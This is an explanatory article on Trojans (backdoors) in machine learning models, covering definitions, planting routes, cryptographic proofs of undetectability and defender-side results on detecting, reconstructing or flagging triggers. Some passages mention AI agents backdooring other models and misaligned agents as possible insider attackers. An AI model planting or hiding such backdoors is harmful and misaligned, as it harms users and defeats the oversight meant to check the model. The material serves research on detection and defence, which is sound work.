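# Planting Trojans in machine learning models to find weaknesses or steer outputs

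## What a Trojan in a machine learning model is

A Trojan in a machine learning model is a hidden rule that leaves the model working normally until a particular feature appears in its input, and then makes it produce an output that somebody chose beforehand. The feature is called the trigger and the chosen output is called the payload. Researchers more often call the rule a backdoor, and the two words mean the same thing here. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes an often-cited example, a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) trained on US street signs. It classified stop signs correctly unless they had a special sticker on them, in which case it classified them as speed limit signs. Testing it on ordinary photographs would probably not have revealed the Trojan.

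Both attackers and researchers plant Trojans. A researcher who has planted one knows exactly what is wrong with the model, so the model is a good test for detection tools.

### The definition

A trained model is a function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image, and returns another list. The numbers pass through layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds further constants and applies a fixed non-linear function. A classifier's final numbers are probabilities, one per category, and the category with the highest probability is its answer. Training adjusts the weights to bring the model's outputs on a set of labelled examples as close as possible to the correct labels.

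Two models with the same structure can differ only in their numbers. Liu, Ma and colleagues point out in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* that this makes a neural network harder to inspect for a Trojan than an ordinary program. An analyst can read a program's code and work out at least part of what it does, but a neural network consists only of matrices whose meaning is implicit.

Let *f* be the original model and *g* the altered one. Let *P* be the trigger rule, a function that returns 1 for inputs that count as triggered and 0 for all others, and let *t* be the payload. Then *g* is a backdoored version of *f* if:

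- *g(x) = f(x)* whenever *P(x) = 0*
- *g(x) = t(x)* whenever *P(x) = 1*

The payload may be the same for every input, or it may depend on the input, as when the backdoor swaps two labels.

Published definitions are looser than this one on the first line. Gu and colleagues require only that the altered model reach a target accuracy on test data the user has kept hidden from the attacker. On the second line, they require that triggered inputs get a different answer from the one an honestly trained model would give, and they include untargeted attacks, in which any wrong answer will do. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (Corallo, Conti and colleagues, 2026) replaces the trigger rule with a function that inserts the trigger into a clean input. This is convenient for experiments but narrower, because it assumes that somebody adds something. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues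 (2026) built speech models whose trigger is one person's natural voice. A trigger rule ("this speaker is talking") still describes this case, even though nobody inserts anything.

A backdoor can satisfy the definition and still be useless to the attacker. The documentation of TrojAI, a Trojan-detection programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, lists practical conditions for a useful one. The trigger must be rare in normal use, or the payload will appear during testing and alert the users. Ideally, the attacker can also produce the trigger at will, or at least knows when it will occur.

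### A toy classifier

Suppose a classifier with two inputs, *x1* and *x2*, computes the score 2·*x1* + 0·*x2* and answers "yes" if the score is above zero and "no" otherwise. In clean data, *x2* is always 0. Somebody then changes the second weight from 0 to 5.

| *x1* | *x2* | Original score | Altered score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 (yes) | 2 (yes) |
| −1 | 0 | −2 (no) | −2 (no) |
| −1 | 1 | −2 (no) | 3 (yes) |
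| −3 | 1 | −6 (no) | −1 (no) |

The first two rows are clean inputs. The new term is zero when *x2* is 0, so testing on clean data cannot distinguish the two models. In the third row, the trigger changes the output from "no" to "yes". In the last row, the trigger fails because the altered score with *x2* at 1 is 2·*x1* + 5, which is positive only if *x1* is above −2.5. The backdoor's reliability therefore depends on which values of *x1* occur in practice, and a larger second weight would make it more reliable.

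Clean data do not constrain the second weight, because the input it multiplies, *x2*, is always 0. Values of 0, 5 and −40 fit equally well. Ordinary training adjusts a weight of this kind in proportion to its input, so the weight would stay at its starting value, and an honest developer could end up with a 5 by accident. An attacker who could not change the weights directly could get a similar result by adding training examples in which *x2* is 1 and the label is "yes".

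Larger models also have accidental weaknesses, though these often arise differently. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call some of them "natural Trojans". These are shortcuts that a model learns from its training data, such as always associating cows with grass, and that an attacker can exploit much like a planted trigger.

The change in the toy example is misleadingly easy to see, because a 5 has replaced a 0. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, 2026) describes a working backdoor in a small language model, made by changing 119,300 of its roughly 494 million weights, or 0.02%. Someone without the original model for comparison would not know which weights to check.

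### Three measurements

No real backdoor fits the definition perfectly, so experimenters measure how closely each one does. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. Clean performance is how well the model does its ordinary task when no trigger is present. Leakage, which many papers call the false positive rate, is the share of untriggered inputs on which the payload appears.

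Attack success rate means little without clean accuracy and leakage. If the payload is the label "Sports" and the task is to sort news articles into four equally common categories, a broken model that always answers "Sports" has an attack success rate of 100%. Its clean accuracy of 25% and leakage of 100% show that it is broken. An untouched model, by contrast, has excellent clean performance but no backdoor. Wang and colleagues, who used this task, count only triggered articles whose correct label is not "Sports", so that correct answers don't count as successful attacks. They also ran the same articles through the unaltered model, which mislabeled 1.64% of them as "Sports", compared with 100% for the altered model.

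Although a leaked payload is usually a wrong answer, clean accuracy can hide a rise in leakage because it averages over every kind of error. Three quarters of the articles are not about sport, so a rise of two percentage points in leakage would lower accuracy by at most one and a half points, and an improvement elsewhere could cancel that out. Something like this happened on a small scale in the experiment, where accuracy rose from 72.70% to 73.40% while leakage rose from 1.45% to 1.55%. Leakage can also differ between backdoors with the same attack success. When applied to the same better-trained model, poisoned training data and direct weight editing both reached 100% attack success, but leakage was 1.25% with poisoned data and 0.95% with weight editing.

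Leakage also depends heavily on the test set. One of the speech models that Krčo and colleagues altered produced the payload on 92.4% of the target speaker's clips. On clean recordings from LibriSpeech, which the team had also used in training, leakage was zero, so a test on LibriSpeech alone would have suggested that the backdoor was very well hidden. On FLEURS, which the team had not used in training, leakage was 19.46%, and the word error rate rose from 9.90% to 26.32%.

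### What a backdoor is not

Several other attacks produce similar headlines. They differ in what the attacker changes, and so in where a defender has to look.

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has modified to make a model get it wrong, without changing the model. In the toy classifier before its alteration, *x2* has no effect, so an attacker would have to push *x1* across zero. Gu and colleagues describe adversarial examples as bugs in non-malicious models. They expect backdoors to remain possible even if those bugs are fixed, because neural networks are meant to recognise properties of inputs and treat inputs with those properties specially. Researchers have also found single patterns that cause an unaltered model to misclassify many different images. From the outside, such a pattern looks a lot like a trigger, but a trigger works because someone altered the model to respond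 to it.

Prompt injection attacks a language model without changing its weights. The attacker hides instructions in text the model will read, such as a web page, and this works because the untrusted text enters the same input as the developer's instructions. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) points out that a defender who controls the input can at least try to find and filter the injected instructions. With a backdoor in the weights, there may be nothing to filter, because harmless-looking content can trigger it.

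Data poisoning can be confused with a backdoor because it is one of the main methods of planting one, but it can also have other results. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, distinguish poisoning that degrades a model's performance overall, poisoning that changes its answer on a few chosen inputs, and poisoning that creates a backdoor. Cruder forms of poisoning tend to show up in testing. Gu and colleagues cite an attack on a jointly trained model in which poisoning 10% of the data caused one category to be misclassified 99% of the time, which a routine accuracy check would probably have caught. An attacker who can edit the model's weights can also plant a backdoor without poisoning any data.

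Malicious code packed in a model file is a different problem, and an older kind of malware. Many developers share models in pickle, a Python file format that can run almost any function while a computer is loading the file, so the code can do harm before the model receives any input. In *PickleBall*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) found in March 2025 that 44.9% of the popular model repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public host of models, still contained pickle files. A safer format, SafeTensors, prevents this attack by storing only the values of the weights, but it doesn't protect against a backdoor, which is in the weights themselves.

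Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish basic backdoors from a related idea that goes beyond the definition, "secret loyalties", in which a model would work towards an attacker's goals across many situations without any specific trigger.

### How a backdoor gets in

Modern models have long supply chains, and each stage gives an attacker a different amount of control. *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (Wang, Hassan and Akhtar, 2022) lists three points at which a third party can interfere: the training data, the training itself and the finished model. Insiders can also interfere.

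An attacker who can only tamper with public training data has the least access. In the scenario that Corallo and colleagues test, a malicious data provider can alter a fraction of the examples but does not control the training and knows nothing about the model's structure. The size of modern crowdsourced datasets helps this attacker. According to TrojAI's documentation, they contain on the order of a billion data points, which is far too many to clean or monitor.

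A malicious contractor who trains the model for a customer has much more freedom. Gu and colleagues assume this attacker can add training examples, change the training algorithm's settings or write the weights by hand. The contractor must still use the model structure the customer specified, and the customer will check accuracy on data the contractor does not have.

The third route is a downloaded checkpoint, a saved set of weights that others can run or train further. Liu and colleagues imagine an attacker who downloads a company's self-driving model, alters it and republishes it. This attacker can read every weight but usually lacks the original training data. Someone could also tamper with a checkpoint at a vendor or in transit. A backdoor can persist when the user adapts the model to a new task. In *Trained to betray*, Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026)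 discuss how poisoned data or checkpoints could lead coding agents (language models connected to programming tools) to run an attacker's code.

An insider at the developer may have all of this access at once. Banerjee and Aarne list insiders as likely attackers, along with nation states, terrorist organisations and misaligned AI agents.

### Origins, and a second meaning

Krčo and colleagues credit Geigel (2013) with the first hidden Trojan in a neural network, a proof of concept whose weights encoded a malicious payload that a specific input triggered. It was not quite a backdoor in the present sense, because it also needed modified code around the network to interpret the data as a payload. *BadNets* (2017) put the backdoor entirely in the weights, and Vassilev and colleagues call it the first backdoor poisoning attack.

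*Neural Trojans* used the word "Trojan" in October 2017, in a warning about networks obtained from elsewhere. Liu and colleagues presented their "trojaning attack" in February 2018, and people sometimes mistake their paper for the first on the subject. Their attack was new in that it needed no access to the original training data. It generated a trigger from the model itself and then retrained part of the network, which caused an average of 2.35% additional errors on the original test data.

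"AI-based Trojan" has since acquired a second meaning. In the older sense, the Trojan is in a model's learned weights, as when an engineer creates one by poisoning a dataset by hand. In the newer sense, an AI agent plants the Trojan, which may instead be malicious code in ordinary software. Both senses apply when an agent backdoors a model. Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TrojanMaxxing*, got agents to backdoor image-reading models by asking them to, and *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026) describes a language model that backdoored other language models for $1.74 a run. The formal definition concerns the weights, so it applies whether a person or an agent planted the Trojan.

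## Proofs that a backdoor can be hidden from inspection

A proof can show that no efficient test will detect a backdoor, including tests nobody has invented yet, while an experiment can show only that a particular test missed a particular backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first proofs of this kind. Like most proofs in cryptography, they assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.

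"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of an outside firm that trains a loan classifier for a bank. The firm could plant a backdoor and then sell applicants a "profile-cleaning" service that changes a few unimportant digits of an application so that the classifier approves it.

### What "undetectable" means

The definition involves three algorithms:

- *Train* is the honest method. It takes data and returns a classifier that answers +1 or −1.
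- *Backdoor* takes the same data and returns a backdoored classifier and a secret key.
- *Activate* takes an input *x* and the key, and returns a nearby input *x′* for which the backdoored classifier gives the opposite answer.

"Nearby" means that the distance between *x* and *x′* is below a fixed limit. Each input can have its own triggered version, which the planter uses the key to find, so the trigger need not be a single sticker that works on every input.

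Training involves random choices, so *Train* and *Backdoor* can each return many different models. Suppose a tester receives one model and has to decide which algorithm produced it. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient tester can do noticeably better than guessing. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of a security parameter *n*, which roughly measures the size of the secret. It does not do noticeably better than guessing if its chance of answering "backdoored" differs between models from *Train* and models from *Backdoor* only by an amount that shrinks faster than any inverse power of *n*, such as 1/*n* or 1/*n*².

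A backdoor is black-box undetectable if testers who can only query the model cannot detect it, and white-box undetectable if even testers who can read every weight cannot. Both terms describe the defender's access, since the planter controls the training.

A model with an undetectable backdoor must be about as accurate on clean inputs as an honestly trained model. If it were noticeably less accurate, measuring its accuracy would be an efficient way to detect the backdoor.

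### A lock made from a digital signature

The black-box construction works on any classifier, and the planter does not need the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues introduce it with a simpler version based on a checksum. The planter divides the input numbers into *n* groups and adds a component that checks whether the count of non-negative numbers in each group is odd or even. The backdoor activates only if all *n* results match a secret pattern. For any given input, a randomly chosen pattern matches with probability 2^−*n*, which is practically zero for *n* = 2,048. The planter can make any input match by flipping at most one sign per group. But anyone who reads the network can also read the pattern.

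A digital signature fixes this. The owner of a secret signing key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed ones. Such schemes exist if one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Almost all modern cryptography needs at least this assumption.

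The backdoored model treats its input as three parts: a message *w*, a single bit *y* and a candidate signature *σ*. It then follows this rule:

- If *σ* is a valid signature of *w* and *y*, the answer is the one that *y* selects.
- Otherwise, the answer is the original model's.

The planter can turn any input into a triggered one by overwriting only *y* and *σ*, and the attack succeeds 100% of the time by construction. To see the two models disagree, a tester would have to forge a valid signature and query an input that contains it. Reading the weights does not help, because they contain only the public key. Seeing the planter's earlier triggered inputs does not help either, because old signatures don't make new ones easier to forge. Goldwasser and colleagues call this last property non-replicability.

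Reading the weights may well reveal that the model contains a signature checker. Goldwasser and colleagues show that one type of checker fits into a network four layers deep. They suspect it would look fairly natural but could not prove this. The trigger is therefore provably hidden from everyone, but the backdoor's existence is provably hidden only from people who cannot see the weights.

They also consider a buyer who trains the model further. Ordinary inputs never contain a valid signature, so the checker always rejects them. As with the second weight in the toy classifier, small changes to the checker's weights typically make no difference to the result, so further training doesn't change them. They prove that running three copies of a whole network and taking a majority vote can protect it in this way, since changing one weight can affect only one copy, though an inspector would easily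 notice the three identical copies.

### Hiding the key in the random numbers

To hide a backdoor from someone who reads every weight, Goldwasser and colleagues turn to models with a random first layer. In the random Fourier features method, the trainer draws random weight vectors *a1*, …, *am*, never changes them, and trains only the final weights *w1*, …, *wm*. The classifier's answer is the sign of

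*w1*·cos(2π(*a1*·*x* + *b1*)) + … + *wm*·cos(2π(*am*·*x* + *bm*))

Here *a1*·*x* means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, and the *b*s are random offsets. An honest trainer draws every entry of the vectors from a standard bell curve.

A dishonest trainer chooses a secret vector *k*, the key, then draws each *a* so that *a*·*k* is very close to half an odd number, such as 0.5 or 3.5. Adding *k* to an input shifts the angle inside each cosine by 2π times that number, which is 7π for 3.5. Shifting a cosine by an odd multiple of π reverses its sign, so every term in the sum changes sign and the answer flips.

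Along the secret direction, the planted vectors lie in thin, evenly spaced layers, so mathematicians call the arrangement "Gaussian pancakes". In all other directions they look like ordinary random vectors. Deciding whether such a direction exists is a version of a problem called continuous learning with errors. A method that solved it could also find short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on the difficulty of lattice problems for encryption that should withstand quantum computers.

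The planter tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Even if the bank supplied the data, dictated the algorithm and demanded a mathematical proof that the firm had run it correctly, the model could still contain a backdoor unless the bank also controlled the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that poisoning the training data could not hide a backdoor this well.

The same key works on every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract one from the other and obtain the key. The signature construction avoids this weakness. Altering fewer numbers in the input makes the trigger subtler but weakens the guarantee. If an input has 10,000 numbers and the key alters only 100 of them, the proof relies on a lattice problem in about 100 dimensions rather than 10,000.

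The other white-box construction uses rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The network computes ReLU(*a*·*x*) for many random vectors *a*, averages the results, and outputs +1 if the average exceeds a threshold and −1 otherwise. The planter draws the vectors with slightly more spread along one secret direction, which involves only a few of the input numbers. Adding a multiple of that direction to an input spreads out the values of *a*·*x*. Because the ReLUs discard the negative values, the average rises past the threshold. The backdoor can change outputs only from −1 to +1.

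Detecting the extra spread is an instance of sparse principal component analysis, or sparse PCA. Researchers believe this problem is hard because solving it would also solve the planted clique problem, which is detecting whether someone has hidden a group of mutually connected nodes in a random graph. The guarantee is weaker than the one for random Fourier features, because the proof shows that a tester's advantage over guessing goes to zero as the network grows, but not that it does so faster than every inverse power of the network's size.

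### What the key is worth

An undetectable backdoor gives its planter little advantage if anyone can flip the model's answers with a small change to the input, without the key. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) make this criticism of the random Fourier features construction in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, and credit it to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. They write that an attacker without the key can efficiently do better than the planter.

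The formula suggests why. The key's length is more than 2, but moving an input by only 1 in a random direction already changes the angle inside a typical cosine by about a full turn, which scrambles the terms. The sum then has a roughly even chance of changing sign, so a few random attempts are usually enough to change it. Goldwasser and colleagues argued that their key needs a far smaller change than natural adversarial examples do, but their figure for natural examples comes from a general upper limit, and particular models can be much more fragile.

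Similar arithmetic applies to the ReLU network. Suppose inputs have length 1, the variance along the secret direction is 2 instead of 1, and the planter adds twice the secret direction to an input. The standard deviation of *a*·*x* rises from 1 to 3. An attacker who knows nothing about the backdoor can get the same result by tripling the input. That change has the same length, but it alters every number in the input instead of a few. In the signature construction, by contrast, only the holder of the signing key can find adversarial examples in the backdoored model, provided the honest model has none of its own.

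Bogdanov and colleagues therefore measure a backdoor's strength, which compares what the planter can do with the best that any efficient outsider can do. Their proof covers networks of any depth that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a frozen random matrix *A*, which compresses *n* input numbers into *m*.
- The later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, like pixel values.

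The key is a list *z* of *n* numbers, each +1 or −1. The planter picks *z* first and then draws the matrix *A* so that *Az* is almost zero. Since *A*(*x* + *z*) = *Ax* + *Az*, the inputs *x* and *x* + *z* produce almost the same output. When *n* is much larger than *m*, nearly every honestly drawn random matrix has such a list, because there are 2^*n* possible lists. Finding one for a given matrix is hard, and that difficulty again rests on lattice problems. By choosing the list first, the planter avoids the search and still gets a matrix that looks very much like an honestly drawn one.

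The resemblance is statistical, so it limits all tests, even those with unlimited computing power. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the rate at which the best test flags backdoored models exceeds its rate for models without a backdoor by at most about √(*m*/*n*). The backdoor's strength grows as 2^(*n*/*m*), divided by about √(*nm*) and by a factor for how much the later layers distort distances.

If *n* = 100,000 and *m* = 1,000, then *n*/*m* = 100 and √(*m*/*n*) = 0.1. If half of all models had the backdoor, the best possible tester would classify about 55% of them correctly. The main term of the strength, 2^100, is about 1.3 × 10^30, and dividing by √(*nm*) = 10,000 leaves 1.3 × 10^26. Distortion can greatly reduce this. Bogdanov and colleagues analyse networks with "leaky" ReLUs, which shrink negative numbers instead of removing them, commonly by a factor of 100. In the worst case, each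 layer divides the guaranteed strength by 100, so thirteen layers would remove almost all of it. The real advantage could be much larger than the guaranteed one.

They also prove that the limit on detection is nearly exact. The squares of the weights in a backdoored matrix add up to slightly less than they should, because the rows have almost no component along *z*. At *n*/*m* = 100 the shortfall is only about 7% of a standard deviation, which is very hard to detect in a single model. It would be easier to detect across a supplier's whole catalogue, since the combined shortfall for 200 backdoored models would be about one standard deviation.

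The team built a small demonstration on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 pixel greyscale images of clothing. The first layer compressed 784 pixels into 256 numbers, and a simple classifier using the network's output was about 89% accurate. In the network's representation, a picture of an ankle boot with a scaled-up key added was much closer to the original picture than a picture of another ankle boot was. But the theorem guarantees very little at this size, because *n*/*m* is just above 3. This makes √(*m*/*n*) 0.57 and 2^(*n*/*m*) about 8, compared with a divisor of 448.

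In separate tests on single random matrices with 100 inputs, planted keys reduced the length of *Az* to less than 10^−9, while the best of three other search methods reduced it to between 0.03 and 0.13. The statistical proof does not cover keys this strong. Bogdanov and colleagues think efficient tests might still miss them, but leave the question open.

This backdoor lets the planter make a changed input pass for the original but, unlike the others, doesn't let them choose the model's answer. It could still do harm, for example if a filter has to recognise that two images differ. An honest developer could also use it, by revealing *z* to prove that they had trained the model.

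### From random layers to ordinary networks

The white-box proofs above need a precise description of how honest weights are distributed. This is easy for a frozen random layer, whose honest weights follow a known bell curve. Ordinary networks also start with random weights, but training changes them, and nobody has a formula for the resulting distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues call their white-box constructions a proof of concept and leave open whether a planter could hide a backdoor in the random starting weights and have it survive training.

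Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) used a different method, which extends to some language models. They convert a network into a circuit of logical operations, plant the backdoor there, obfuscate the circuit and convert it back into a network. They use indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that no efficient observer can tell which of two programs with the same size and behaviour it came from. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that this technique is far too inefficient for practical use, and that even the honest models in the proof have to contain obfuscated circuits. The proof therefore does not show that a backdoored model would be hard to distinguish from a normally trained one.

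Draguns and colleagues (2024) built cryptographic functions directly into the weights of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) says that no efficient attacker can make such a model reveal its hidden behaviour, even by reading the weights, but that the construction is not fully white-box undetectable. An inspector might therefore find suspicious circuitry but be unable to discover what it does. So failing to elicit bad behaviour is weak evidence that a model is clean. None of these results shows that someone could invisibly give an ordinarily trained language model a trigger that makes it produce text of their choice.

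### Attempts on trained image classifiers

Two teams tried in 2026 to plant backdoors in widely used kinds of image classifiers that would stay undetectable even to someone who can inspect the weights (white-box undetectability). In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) start with a trained classifier and edit only its last few layers. They strengthen the weights along secret directions that involve few neurons, so that a signal passes from layer to layer and ends at the target category. The trigger is a faint pattern across the image that they optimise to start this signal. They also add random noise to every column of weights they edit.

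Choudhary and colleagues add the noise to make their proof possible. They compare the backdoored model with a reference model, which is the same classifier with the noise but without the backdoor, and prove that telling the two apart is as hard as sparse PCA. They also prove that suitably small noise changes almost none of the classifier's answers if the classifier was confident enough to begin with. In their experiments, the reference model agreed with the original classifier on 97.17% to 99.97% of images.

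Eggen and colleagues object that the reference model would not occur naturally. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this does not matter, because the reference model is harmless and a sound detector should not flag it. That is a fair point about backdoor detectors, but a cautious buyer might be willing to reject both models. An honest supplier has no obvious reason to add noise to selected columns of weights, and the proof does not rule out a test for the noise. A buyer who had the original checkpoint could compare the two files.

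The measured accuracies raise another problem. If no efficient test can separate the backdoored model from the reference model, the two should be about equally accurate. On CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), they often were not:

| Dataset | Network | Reference accuracy | Backdoored accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional network | 80.0% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
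| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision Transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| SVHN | Small convolutional network | 90.9% | 85.2% | 75.5% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| SVHN | Vision Transformer | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |

A buyer who knew what accuracy to expect from ResNet-18 on SVHN would often notice a drop of nine percentage points. The guarantee therefore does not yet hold for some of the networks tested, which is consistent with the theorem because it describes what happens as layers become wider and wider. The attack fares much better with the Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10. Across all the experiments, three published detectors did only slightly better than guessing, with an average advantage of 0.12, where 1 is perfect. Other tests might do better.

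Eggen and colleagues don't use the artificial reference model, but they also don't prove that their backdoor is hidden. Their method finds a direction that already separates two categories inside a trained network, keeps only its largest components, and amplifies it in the final layer. They then optimise a trigger that pushes images along that direction. They conjecture that no practical test could distinguish the resulting network from a normally trained one, as long as the buyer has no clean model for comparison. The sparse PCA proof doesn't carry over because it needs random weights and a randomly chosen direction, whereas here an inspector could estimate the direction from the model's own categories. They also have no clear rule for how strong the amplification can be before it becomes detectable.

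In experiments on ResNet-18 and Vision Transformers, the backdoored models put 85% to 100% of triggered images in the target category. Clean models often made the same mistake on the same images, so the attack success rate alone overstates the backdoor's effect. With one pair of blood cell types, the trigger fooled a clean Vision Transformer 0% of the time and the backdoored one 89% of the time. When the trigger was meant to make automobiles look like trucks, the rates were 91% and 95%, a difference within the margin of error.

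## Proofs of what a defender can recover or remove

The undetectability proofs concern a defender who has a suspect model but has never seen a triggered input. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers a better-informed defender, who has labelled examples of triggered and untriggered inputs and wants to work out the trigger rule. If the rule is "this word appears", blocking the word is enough. But a rule such as "the text is in this style" covers an unlimited number of inputs, and an attacker who knows the rule can always write a new input that fits it.

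Kaneko proves that poisoned labels cannot give a trigger rule the protection of a digital signature, which nobody without the key can learn to forge. A rule with that protection would be the hardest to recover.

### Planting a rule through labels means learning it

The proof covers attacks in which the rule affects training only through the labels. The attacker decides which training inputs count as triggered and pairs those with the payload. The attacker may also choose what kinds of inputs to include, and may even run the training. But the model's structure, starting weights, settings and random choices must not depend on the rule, and the training inputs must come from the same source as those on which the backdoor will be used. The argument has four steps:

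1. Let *S* be the attacker's labelled sample and *Train* the training procedure. If the attack works, the model *Train(S)* produces the payload on most triggered inputs and on few others.
2. Let *B* be a check for the payload, and define *h(x)* = *B(Train(S), x)*. In words, run the trained model on *x* and answer "triggered" if the payload appears.
3. Then *h* is a classifier for the trigger rule. It misses a trigger only when the backdoor fails, and gives a false alarm only when the payload leaks. If the backdoor fails on 10% of triggered inputs and leaks on 2% of the others, and half of all inputs are triggered, *h* is wrong 6% of the time.
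4. *Train* gets all its information about the rule from *S*. A defender with another sample of the same size from the same source can therefore run the same procedure, and is as likely to get a working classifier as the attacker was to get a working backdoor.

Conversely, if no efficient algorithm can learn a rule from examples, *Train* cannot learn it either, so the backdoor will not work. A secret key does not help the attacker. If the key is part of the input when the model runs, a defender who sees the whole input can read it. If the key is in the weights, it got there through the labels, so the four steps apply.

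The defender gets a classifier that can recognise triggers without making clear what they have in common. A defender who has the backdoored model and knows the payload could recognise triggers more easily by running the model and looking for the payload. The lemma is more useful when the payload looks like an ordinary output, such as a wrong category, because the defender can instead train a new model to answer "triggered" or "not triggered".

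### Experiments on four language models

Kaneko tested the prediction on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Each input was a list of sixteen numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, an input counted as triggered if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, each number had a secret multiplier, and an input counted as triggered if the sum of the products left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024.

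The attacker trained each model on 10,000 triggered examples along with untriggered ones. The defender trained a fresh copy of the same model on the same number of labelled examples to answer yes or no. Each score below is the mean of the accuracy on triggered inputs and the accuracy on untriggered inputs, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
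|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

Both rules were secret, so secrecy alone did not protect the easy one. With the hard rule, the attacker's models scored 82% to 87% on the examples they had trained on, so they had memorised many of the examples without learning the rule. Learning such multipliers is a recognised hard problem in cryptography when there are many of them, but sixteen are too few to guarantee that difficulty. The experiment shows that ordinary training fails on the hard rule, but not whether a better algorithm would also fail.

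Kaneko also varied the difficulty gradually, using rules that required from one to ten particular strings to appear together. The attacker and the defender needed about the same number of examples to get below 5% error. On a scale with roughly threefold steps, their medians were equal or one step apart, and the attacker never needed more than the defender. The attacker and the defender also scored similarly on three published attacks: 86% and 84% when the trigger was a sentence structure, 79% and 80% when it was a writing style, and 90% and 88% when it was a statistical pattern of words.

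### Where the triggered examples come from

In most of these experiments the defender was given correctly labelled examples, and in the first experiment, half of all inputs contained the trigger. A real defender might get examples from red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) or from investigating an attack, but a buyer who has just downloaded a model usually has none. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights alone does not provide these examples, and that an attacker can make them harder to find by keeping triggers rare.

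In one experiment, the defender had to find its own examples. It used trigger inversion, a search for inputs that force a chosen output, to suggest likely triggers, then ran the backdoored model on them to see which produced the payload. For rules with one or two strings, this worked as well as having the correct labels. For three to eight strings, the defender needed about three times as many examples. For ten strings, most runs did not get below 5% error even with 10,000 examples. The search also required the defender to know the payload, which is a considerable advantage.

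Reconstructing a backdoor's rule is a different task from detecting, eliciting or removing the backdoor. A detector only has to report that a model has a backdoor, and could do so without knowing the trigger. Eliciting a backdoor means finding one input that produces the payload, and a single example may reveal little about the rule. A defender who knows the rule may still be unable to elicit the backdoor. In the signature construction, anyone who finds the public key in the weights can recognise a triggered input, but only the planter can make one. Removing a backdoor may not require any knowledge of the rule, and a defender who has reconstructed the rule can block triggered inputs without removing the backdoor.

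### Flagging a trigger when it arrives

A defender who monitors a model in use does not have to search for the trigger, because the attacker eventually has to send it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this case as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a source of inputs and an original model *f* from some class of models.
2. Chance picks the trigger *x\** from that source.
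3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model *f\** from the same class. It must give a different answer from *f* on *x\**, but may differ on at most a fraction *ε* of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f\** with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which. The defender can read the whole model.

The trigger in the second step has to be random. Suppose every model in the class answers "yes" on exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose an *f* that answers "yes" on the trigger and an *f\** that answers "yes" on another input chosen at random. In both cases the defender would see a model that answers "yes" on one random input, together with an unrelated input, and could only guess which model it had been given.

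With unlimited computing time, the defender can use the suspect model to label a random sample of inputs and learn a new model from that sample. The sample has to be small enough that it probably misses the inputs on which *f* and *f\** differ. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and flags an incoming input if most of the new models disagree with the suspect model on it.

Whether this works depends on *ε* and on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible combination. If the VC dimension is 100 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the defender can use samples of about 200,000 inputs, and the proof guarantees the right answer about 99.85% of the time. If the backdoor affects one input in a thousand, the samples can contain only about 200 inputs, and the same calculation guarantees nothing. Christiano and colleagues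 prove that, up to a constant factor, no defence can do better. A rarer backdoor is easier to flag in this game because it is less typical of the model's behaviour.

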